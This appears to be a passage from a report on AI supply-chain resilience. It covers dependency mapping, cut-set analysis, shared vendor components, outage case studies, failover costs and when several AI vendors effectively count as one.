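AI bills of materials are even less informative. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Only 39% named a dataset. Almost all had something in the description field, but only 0.22% had a meaningful description. Some of these gaps may come from the tool that generated the files, since several fields, including intended use, were empty in every file.

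Registers of contracts look better, though the evidence is older. Regulators analysed 947 registers in a 2024 trial of the DORA registers, according to PostTrade 360's *ESAs quality in registers of information under DORA not out of reach*. CMS's *EBA/EIOPA/ESMA* (2024) reports that only 6.5% passed all 116 checks, but half of the rest failed fewer than five. Most errors were missing mandatory information. The trial took place before the registers became compulsory, and a register can pass a format check without naming every supplier.

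CISA wants SBOMs to be complete enough that if a component isn't listed, a buyer can conclude that a newly discovered flaw in it doesn't affect the product. Most aren't yet that complete. Zięba-Kozarzewski tested a security system that ignored flaws in any component with no recorded path to the main program. It ignored five of 14 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, including Log4Shell. All five were in one deliberately vulnerable program, so the test can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Still, it is a reason why a missing link should be treated as "unknown" rather than "independent".

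### Four products and their cut sets

Suppose an organisation has four AI products and its service continues if any one of them works. All four receive their requests through gateway G.

| Product | Model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | Cloud 1 |
| B | X | Cloud 2 |
| C | A fine-tune of open base Q | Cloud 1 |
| D | Q | The organisation's own servers, S |

The minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that stop the service, take four steps to find:

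1. Leave G aside and write down what stops each product. X or cloud 1 stops A, X or cloud 2 stops B, Q or cloud 1 stops C, and Q or S stops D.
2. Combine the products that share a model. To stop both A and B, either X must fail or both clouds must. To stop both C and D, either Q must fail or cloud 1 and S must.
3. Take one way of stopping A and B and one way of stopping C and D. The four combinations are {X, Q}, {X, cloud 1, S}, {cloud 1, cloud 2, Q} and {cloud 1, cloud 2, S}. In the last one cloud 1 comes up twice but needs to fail only once.
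4. Add {G}, since nothing works without the gateway.

None of the five sets contains another, so all are minimal. The four products depend on two model families, three hosts and one gateway, and losing the gateway alone stops all four. The vendors' own systems would add more sets, but each would involve at least three failures.

C and D each have their own copy of Q's weights, so Q can't have an outage. But both products would have to stop using Q if, for example, someone found a backdoor in the weights or a government banned the model. The sets that apply therefore depend on whether the failure is an outage or a withdrawal. Sets containing Q don't apply to outages, which leaves {G}, {X, cloud 1, S} and {cloud 1, cloud 2, S}. Sets containing S don't apply to withdrawals, because no supplier can take away servers the organisation owns. That leaves {G}, {X, Q} and {cloud 1, cloud 2, Q}.

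These sets cover only failures that stop a product. They don't measure protection against wrong answers or data theft.

### Removing the single point of failure

The organisation can set up direct connections that bypass G, each with its own key. The table assumes that each component is unusable 0.1% of the time, that failures are independent and that switching works. It leaves out outages that require three components to fail at once, which add less than a second of downtime a year.

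| Arrangement | Single points of failure | Pairs that stop the service | Time lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything through G | G | X and Q | 8.8 hours |
| Direct connection to D | None | G and Q; G and S; X and Q | 95 seconds |
| Direct connections to A and B | None | G and X; X and Q | 63 seconds |
| Direct connections to B and D | None | X and Q | 32 seconds |

One direct connection removes nearly all the downtime. A second works best if it leads to a different model on a different host. After that, the two models are the weakest point, and only a product with a third, unrelated model would remove the last pair.

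Nobody should promise 32 seconds of downtime a year, because when an estimate is that low, any real downtime will probably come from something missing from the map.

### Treating unknown links

Every map has links that the auditor can't confirm. Investigating all of them would take too long, and leaving them out would treat them as absent. Instead, the auditor can calculate the cut sets with and without each unconfirmed link, then investigate the links that change the result.

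Suppose the auditor doesn't know whether the gateway runs on cloud 1, whether C also stores its files on cloud 2, or whether X is a fine-tune of Q.

| If the link exists | With everything through G | With direct connections to B and D |
|---|---|---|
| G runs on cloud 1 | Cloud 1 becomes a single point of failure, and downtime doubles to 17.5 hours | No change |
| C also needs cloud 2 | One new set of three: {X, cloud 2, S} | The same new set |
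| X is a fine-tune of Q | Q becomes a single point of failure for flaws in its weights | The same |

X's ancestry comes first, because it could undermine all four products in either arrangement. Establishing it may require testing the weights or asking the model provider directly. Finding out where the gateway runs is urgent only until the direct connections work. After that, its location makes no difference, because the only products that still need it, A and C, already depend on cloud 1. C's file storage can wait.

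Checking links one at a time can miss links that are dangerous only in combination. Suppose the connections to B and D are direct, but the auditor suspects that both products also need cloud 1, perhaps B for its database and D to check its software licence. Either link alone would create two new pairs but no single point of failure. If both links exist, all four products need cloud 1, and losing it stops the service.

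The auditor should therefore also calculate the result with every unknown link present. Adding a required component can never make a product more reliable, so this is the worst case, and leaving out all the unknown links gives the best case. If the worst case is acceptable, the auditor doesn't need to investigate further. Otherwise, a computer can try every combination of unknown links, since even ten links give only 1,024 combinations.

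Unlikely links can still matter. If there is a 5% chance that B and D both need cloud 1, and cloud 1 is down 8.8 hours a year, the expected loss is about 26 minutes a year, compared with 32 seconds from the confirmed links.

### How maps go wrong

Many maps list only direct suppliers. For the four vendors in the example, such a list would show no overlap. Asking which model and cloud each vendor uses would reveal X and cloud 1, but not Q if C's vendor describes its fine-tune as its own model. The auditor can reasonably stop tracing when every product on the market depends on the next component, as is nearly true of TSMC, or when knowing about it wouldn't change what the organisation buys or prepares for.

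Another mistake is to treat a company as a single component. A box labelled "Amazon" might stand for a region, a control plane, a marketplace account or a chip designer. If two products run in distant Amazon regions, a power cut in one region may leave the other product running, but both depend on Amazon's willingness to serve them. The map therefore needs separate entries for the region, which can have an outage, and the company, which can withdraw service.

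The organisation's own login and payment systems belong on the map alongside its suppliers, but maps often leave them out because no AI request seems to pass through them. A shared company login adds {login} to the list of cut sets, and direct connections around G don't remove it. If one company card pays for A, B and C, an expired card could lead all three vendors to suspend service in the same week.

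A correct map can also become wrong within a few months. In one week of March 2023, companies announced more than a dozen products that depended on GPT-4, according to Bommasani and colleagues. CISA asks for a new SBOM with every software release, but acknowledges that this could overwhelm both vendors and customers of cloud services because those services change so often. A buyer needs a way to decide which changes deserve attention.

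### When to revise the map

The auditor should recheck the affected links when:

- a vendor changes its subprocessor list, its main model or its host;
- a model provider announces that it is retiring a version in use;
- someone buys, sues or sanctions a supplier on the map;
- two products fail or start giving strange answers at about the same time;
- a security warning names a listed component;
- the organisation changes its own gateway, login system or payment method.

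Some changes are unannounced, so each entry also needs an expiry date. Three months is reasonable for a hosted model that the vendor can replace at will, and a year for a fixed-term contract. When an entry expires, the auditor should treat the link as unknown, which is safer than keeping an old "high confidence" label. The auditor should then include the link in the best-case and worst-case calculations until someone checks it again.

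One named person should own the map and keep a copy with the organisation's emergency contacts, outside the systems it covers.

### Testing the map by switching something off

The organisation can test some of the map's predictions by switching off one component. Staff first write down which products should stop and which should continue. They then switch the component off at a quiet time, send real questions to every product, and check the content of the answers as well as whether they arrive. Any result that differs from what staff wrote down points to an error in the map.

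In the example with direct connections to B and D, switching off G should stop only A and C. If B stops too, its direct connection may use a key or an address that G supplies. Switching off the organisation's servers should stop only D. If all four products fail, the login system may run on the same servers.

The organisation can't test a supplier's component this way. If the organisation's firewall blocks all traffic to cloud 1, A and C will stop, but B will keep working even if it depends on cloud 1, because B's vendor can still reach cloud 1 from its own machines. The test could therefore give false reassurance. For components like these, the best evidence comes from real outages. When cloud 1 next fails, staff should record which products stop and compare the result with the map. They can also ask the vendor for its own test results.

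To test for the loss of X, staff should disable A and B together and see whether C and D can handle a normal day's work, because switching off one component at a time doesn't test the pairs. The cut sets assume that any one product can handle the whole load. If D's servers can answer only a tenth of the requests, D can keep the most urgent work going but can't replace the other three. The entry for S should give that limit.

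## Deciding when several vendors count as one

A dependency map may show that an organisation's AI products share a dozen components, but most of those links need no action. If one vendor goes down tomorrow, another can still take over even if both use chips from the same manufacturer, but not if both run in the cloud region that failed. The organisation therefore has to judge each shared component separately for each kind of failure.

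### Four questions about a shared component

1. Must every product use it? A product that can work without it is still a backup.
2. Can it fail by itself? A vendor's own copy of open weights can't have an outage, for example, and some components do harm only if something else fails too.
3. Would the failure reach every product before anyone could switch? A routing fault takes seconds, while a chip shortage takes months.
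4. Is a substitute ready, with enough capacity? Staff should have used it recently for real work.

Several vendors count as one if they all need the same component, it can fail by itself, the failure would take effect before anyone could switch, and no substitute is ready. If a substitute can handle only a third of the work, the organisation has protection for only that third. If nobody knows whether a condition is met, the organisation should assume it is until someone checks.

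Shared errors need a stricter test, because nobody switches to another product when a wrong answer looks right. If one product is meant to check another and both use the same model, they count as one for that purpose, even if other products are on standby.

### Applying the questions

A main product and a backup that run in the same cloud region count as one vendor for outages, but sharing a region doesn't affect whether they make the same mistakes. A backup in another region helps only if staff stay on it long enough. During the July 2026 outage, OpenAI's services began to recover at 11:16 a.m., but a second wave of faults followed. A customer who switched back from a working backup at the first sign of recovery could have lost service twice.

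Two products can also share a host only partly. GitHub (2025) reported that an outage at one provider on 12 June 2025 made Gemini unavailable in its coding assistant, Copilot, and reduced Claude's availability for more than three hours. GitHub didn't name the provider, but Google Cloud, which offers both models, had a large outage that day. Claude probably stayed partly available because GitHub could also reach it through another host.

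If two vendors fine-tune the same open weights and each keeps its own copy, they count as separate for outages. They also count as separate for withdrawal, unless a government bans the model. They count as one for a backdoor in the shared weights, and for errors until a comparison of their mistakes suggests otherwise.

If customers can reach a model only through its provider, they can lose it suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that complying meant disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost access too. The standoff lasted 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer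 with a tested fallback to one of them could have carried on. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce, so buyers shouldn't rule out another suspension.

Two vendors that rely on the same chip maker, such as TSMC, have no ready substitute for it. If it stopped production, their existing machines would keep running, so the vendors still count as separate for outage risk. They count as one only for their ability to grow over the following months and years.

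Two products that share a safety classifier miss the same harmful text and refuse the same harmless requests, so they count as one for those errors. For outages, it matters who runs the classifier. The requests that failed at OpenAI in July included image moderation, so a product built on another company's model could have stopped accepting pictures that day if it used OpenAI to screen them.

The table extends these judgements to the other layers. "One" means that products sharing the component count as a single vendor unless a tested substitute is ready.

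| Shared component | Outage | Shared error | Compromise | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model run by its provider | One, unless another host is ready | One | One | One |
| Base weights, separate copies | Separate | One until tests suggest otherwise | One for a backdoor | Separate, unless a government bans the model |
| Training data or teacher model | Separate | Partly one | One for poisoned data | Separate |
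| Safety classifier | One if its provider runs it | One for misses and false alarms | One for attacks that get past it | One if its provider runs it |
| Cloud region | One | Separate | One if the attacker reaches shared systems | Separate, unless the cloud company also closes the accounts |
| Cloud company, different regions | One for control-plane faults | Separate | One for control-plane attacks | One |
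| Chip maker | Separate for months | One for a flaw in the same chip design | One for a security flaw in the same chip design | Separate for months |
| Driver or inference engine | One if both install a faulty update | One for faults that garble answers | One | Separate for versions already installed |
| Gateway | One | Separate, unless it swaps models | One | One |

### When customers crowd onto the services still running

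A map of suppliers can't show what other customers will do when a service fails. Many will move to the same few alternatives, which may then slow down or fail as well, even if they share no supplier with the failed service.

Suppose provider A handles half of all requests, B and C handle a quarter each, and all three could handle 30% more than usual. If A fails and all its customers move, B and C have room for only 30% of A's requests, so they can answer 65 of every 100 requests across all customers. If B fails instead, A and C can answer 97.5 of every 100. Backups are therefore most likely to run short of capacity when the largest provider fails, which is also when the most customers need them.

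Crowding is hard to prove as the cause of a particular outage. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT was down from 7:14 to 10:07 a.m. Pacific time, and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity also failed that morning. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported that a surge in requests had put Perplexity over capacity. Those requests may well have come from people locked out of ChatGPT, but nobody has shown this. Claude's website gave an error about displaying the page, which could have had many causes. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's outage to surges that one of its internal services had sent to a database, so crowding from other companies doesn't explain it.

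Customers can also crowd onto a service when no other service has failed. Claude failed on 2 March 2026, when people were cancelling ChatGPT subscriptions over OpenAI's agreement to supply US defence networks. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* linked the failure to the surge in users. But most people who reported problems couldn't log in, and Anthropic found that some functions of its API weren't working, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026). Demand may have contributed, but it isn't an established cause. Displaced users may also have overloaded ChatGPT on 3 September 2026, but that hasn't been established either.

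The clearest case is from September 2025, when one of the providers through which Copilot reached Claude had problems and GitHub sent its requests to the others. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2025) attributes the reduced availability that followed to this move. Requests to Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed 7.83% of the time, compared with 0.46% for the newer Sonnet 4. The other providers may have had less capacity set aside for the older model. More than nine in ten requests still succeeded, so crowding at the other providers made the switch less effective but not useless.

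One customer's programs can also cause one another's requests to fail. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which 100 agents sent requests through a gateway. When the provider returned a brief error, every agent waited the same fixed time and tried again. Together they hit the provider's usage limit on each attempt, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The usual remedy is to add a random delay before each retry.

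### Why a switch fails

Providers limit how many requests or tokens an account can use each minute, and a backup account used only for occasional tests may have a low limit. If staff send 600 requests a minute at the busiest time and the backup account allows 120, four in five will fail even though the backup is working normally. The organisation should compare the limit with its busiest hour and ask for an increase in advance. Gateways have their own limits, which can also malfunction. Pandey and Singh describe a bug in which a gateway's usage counter didn't reset properly after a provider error, so customers could stay locked out after the provider recovered.

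Prompts written for one model may work less well on another, though the average loss in tests is small. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned prompts for each of 11 models and tried them on the others. Accuracy on a test of logical inference fell by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for another model improved results on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings of models and worsened them in 16. A buyer can't tell whether switching will improve or worsen its own results without testing its prompts on the second model.

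Output format can cause more trouble than prompt wording when a buyer switches models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which makes customer-service software, looked for a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku in a product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Two of the 11 candidates couldn't reliably produce the structured format the product needed, and another managed it only after the team added examples to the prompt. Otherwise the old prompt worked surprisingly well. Verint could find these problems before its deadline, but a buyer who first tries a backup during an outage will find them while customers wait.

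A format problem may not produce an error message. After the June withdrawal of Fable 5, a developer tried an important workflow on a backup model and found that one step did nothing and reported no error (Kondratiuk, 2026, *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*). This is only one person's account, but it is a good reason to check a backup's results as well as whether it responds.

Contracts and permissions for a backup can also lapse while nobody is using it. The payment card may have expired, or the only person with the key may have left. If the buyer has let the data-processing agreement lapse, staff can't lawfully send customers' records to the backup, even if it works perfectly.

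Even a successful switch takes time. In September 2025, an Anthropic outage pushed the error rate for AI requests at GitLab, another software-development company, to 17.66%. The alert cleared only after Anthropic recovered, according to GitLab's *Error rate SLO violation for anthropic model inferences in ai-gateway* (2025). GitLab's current procedure, described in its *AI Gateway*, lets engineers move a feature from Claude on Google's cloud to Claude on Amazon's in two to five minutes by changing a prepared setting. The ordinary route, a code change and full deployment, takes 30 to 60 minutes. The fast route also requires access to a protected store of secrets, so an engineer who doesn't request access until an outage could lose the time the route was meant to save.

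A fast switch helps more when individual outages are short. If a vendor's 44 hours of downtime a year came as 44 one-hour outages, a 45-minute switch would still leave 33 hours without service, while a five-minute switch would leave fewer than four. If the downtime came as four 11-hour outages, the 45-minute switch would leave three hours without service.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main cost | When it is wasted |
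|---|---|---|---|
| A different model family | Withdrawal of one model; some shared errors | A second set of prompts and tests | For outages, if both models share a region or gateway |
| A second host for the same model | Outages at one host | Another account and reserved capacity | If the second host forwards requests to the first, or the model itself is withdrawn |
| An open-weight model on the organisation's own machines | Outages and withdrawal by outside suppliers | Machines, maintenance and skilled staff | If staff reach it through the same gateway or login; for errors, if it shares a base with the main product |
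| A direct path around the gateway | Gateway outages | Separate keys and regular tests | If the provider on that path runs in the same failed region |
| A manual procedure | Loss of every AI product at once | Staff time, training and slower work | If the instructions or records are in the system that failed |

Two incidents at GitHub show that offering several models can help in one failure but not in another. On 29 July 2026, up to 21% of requests to Fable 5 in Copilot failed, but the other models stayed available. Failures averaged only 0.006% of all Copilot requests, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026). On 13 January 2026, GitHub made a configuration error while updating a model. Error rates in Copilot's chat features averaged 18% and peaked at 100%, GitHub (2026) reported. Switching models couldn't protect users because the fault was in the product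 that connected them to every model. Trouble at OpenAI then delayed full recovery.

A manual procedure is usually the best first step, because it is the only remedy in the table that also works against undiscovered dependencies. It needn't cover everything; a support team could decide in advance which requests staff will answer themselves and which can wait until the next day. If all requests pass through one gateway, the next cheapest improvement is a direct path that bypasses it.

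After that, the choice depends on which failure would do the most harm. A second host makes more sense for outages, because the prompts and tests can stay the same. A different model family is worth the extra work if the organisation fears that its model will be withdrawn or wants one product to check another. An open-weight model on the organisation's own machines protects against more kinds of supplier failure, but the machines may sit idle for most of the year, and the organisation may only be able to afford to run a smaller model.

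### The case for fewer vendors

One very reliable supplier can be better than two ordinary ones. With a β of 0.1, two vendors that are each down 44 hours a year are down together for 4.6 hours. A single supplier with 99.95% uptime is down for 4.4 hours, and its customers never have to switch. If half the switches between the two ordinary vendors fail, their customers lose about 24 hours a year, so even a single supplier with 99.8% uptime (17.5 hours of downtime) would be better. ChatGPT and Claude both had less than 99.8% uptime in the 90 days up to the September outages, so the case for a single supplier is stronger for a large, long-established cloud service than for direct access to either of them.

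A second model may also give worse answers. On Verint's own test set, Amazon's Nova Micro got about nine percentage points fewer questions right than the old model it might have replaced, though most of the other candidates did better than the old model. A weaker model can still be a good emergency backup, even if it is a poor choice for everyday work, because the harm depends on how many requests it handles. Suppose the main model is wrong on 5% of requests and the backup on 15%. If the backup works only during the main model's 44 hours of downtime, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.05%. If it handles half of all requests, the rate rises to 10%.

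Each extra vendor also brings software to secure, and may hold another copy of the organisation's data. If each vendor has a 2% chance of leaking confidential records in a year, three independent vendors have a 5.9% chance of at least one leak. Splitting the records among them would limit the damage from each leak, but then no vendor could fully replace another. Maintainers of shared software can also fix a flaw once for many users.

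Testing is also a continuing cost. Casey and colleagues write that Verint has had to replace retired models about once every 12 months. An organisation with two model families may have to do so twice as often. If it can't afford to keep testing the second model, it may be paying for a backup that won't work.

Having one main supplier is reasonable when the work can wait, people check the answers, and the supplier has a better track record than a realistic pair of alternatives. A small firm that uses AI to draft letters has little reason to buy a second product, though it should still know how to write the letters without AI. The case for a single supplier is stronger if the firm's data is highly confidential or nobody has time to maintain a backup.

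### When rare failures outweigh the average

An average downtime of 4.4 hours a year could mean a few short outages every year or an 18-day withdrawal once every 98 years. The short outages would be a nuisance, but the withdrawal could ruin a company whose only product needs the model. A buyer needs to know how long it could manage without AI. If a plausible failure would last longer than that, a second model or a workable manual procedure is worth having, even if it adds cost and small errors in ordinary years. A good uptime record doesn't rule out such a withdrawal, because a supplier can run its systems perfectly until a government or a commercial dispute ends access.

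The safest choice for each buyer can be dangerous for society. Suppose 100 hospitals all use the same supplier, which is down 0.1% of the time. Each hospital loses 8.8 hours of service a year, and all 100 lose it at the same time. If the hospitals instead split equally among ten suppliers that fail independently and are each down 0.2% of the time, each hospital loses 17.5 hours a year. The total loss doubles, but half the hospitals would almost never be without service at once.

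A single supplier is better than ten less reliable ones if the total harm is the sum of each hospital's loss. But the ten may be better if a hospital that loses service can send patients to a neighbour that still has it, because when a shared supplier fails, every hospital loses service at once and patients have nowhere to go. Shared errors can have a similar effect. If every employer's software makes the same mistake about a job applicant, the applicant is rejected everywhere.

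Individual buyers also bear some of this wider risk. If most customers of the largest provider choose the same backup, it may become overloaded and fail them all when they need it. A buyer can reduce this risk by reserving capacity or choosing a less popular backup. But it has little reason to pay for diversity that mainly protects others, so reducing the risk to a whole industry is largely a job for regulators. The DORA registers are an early step toward this.
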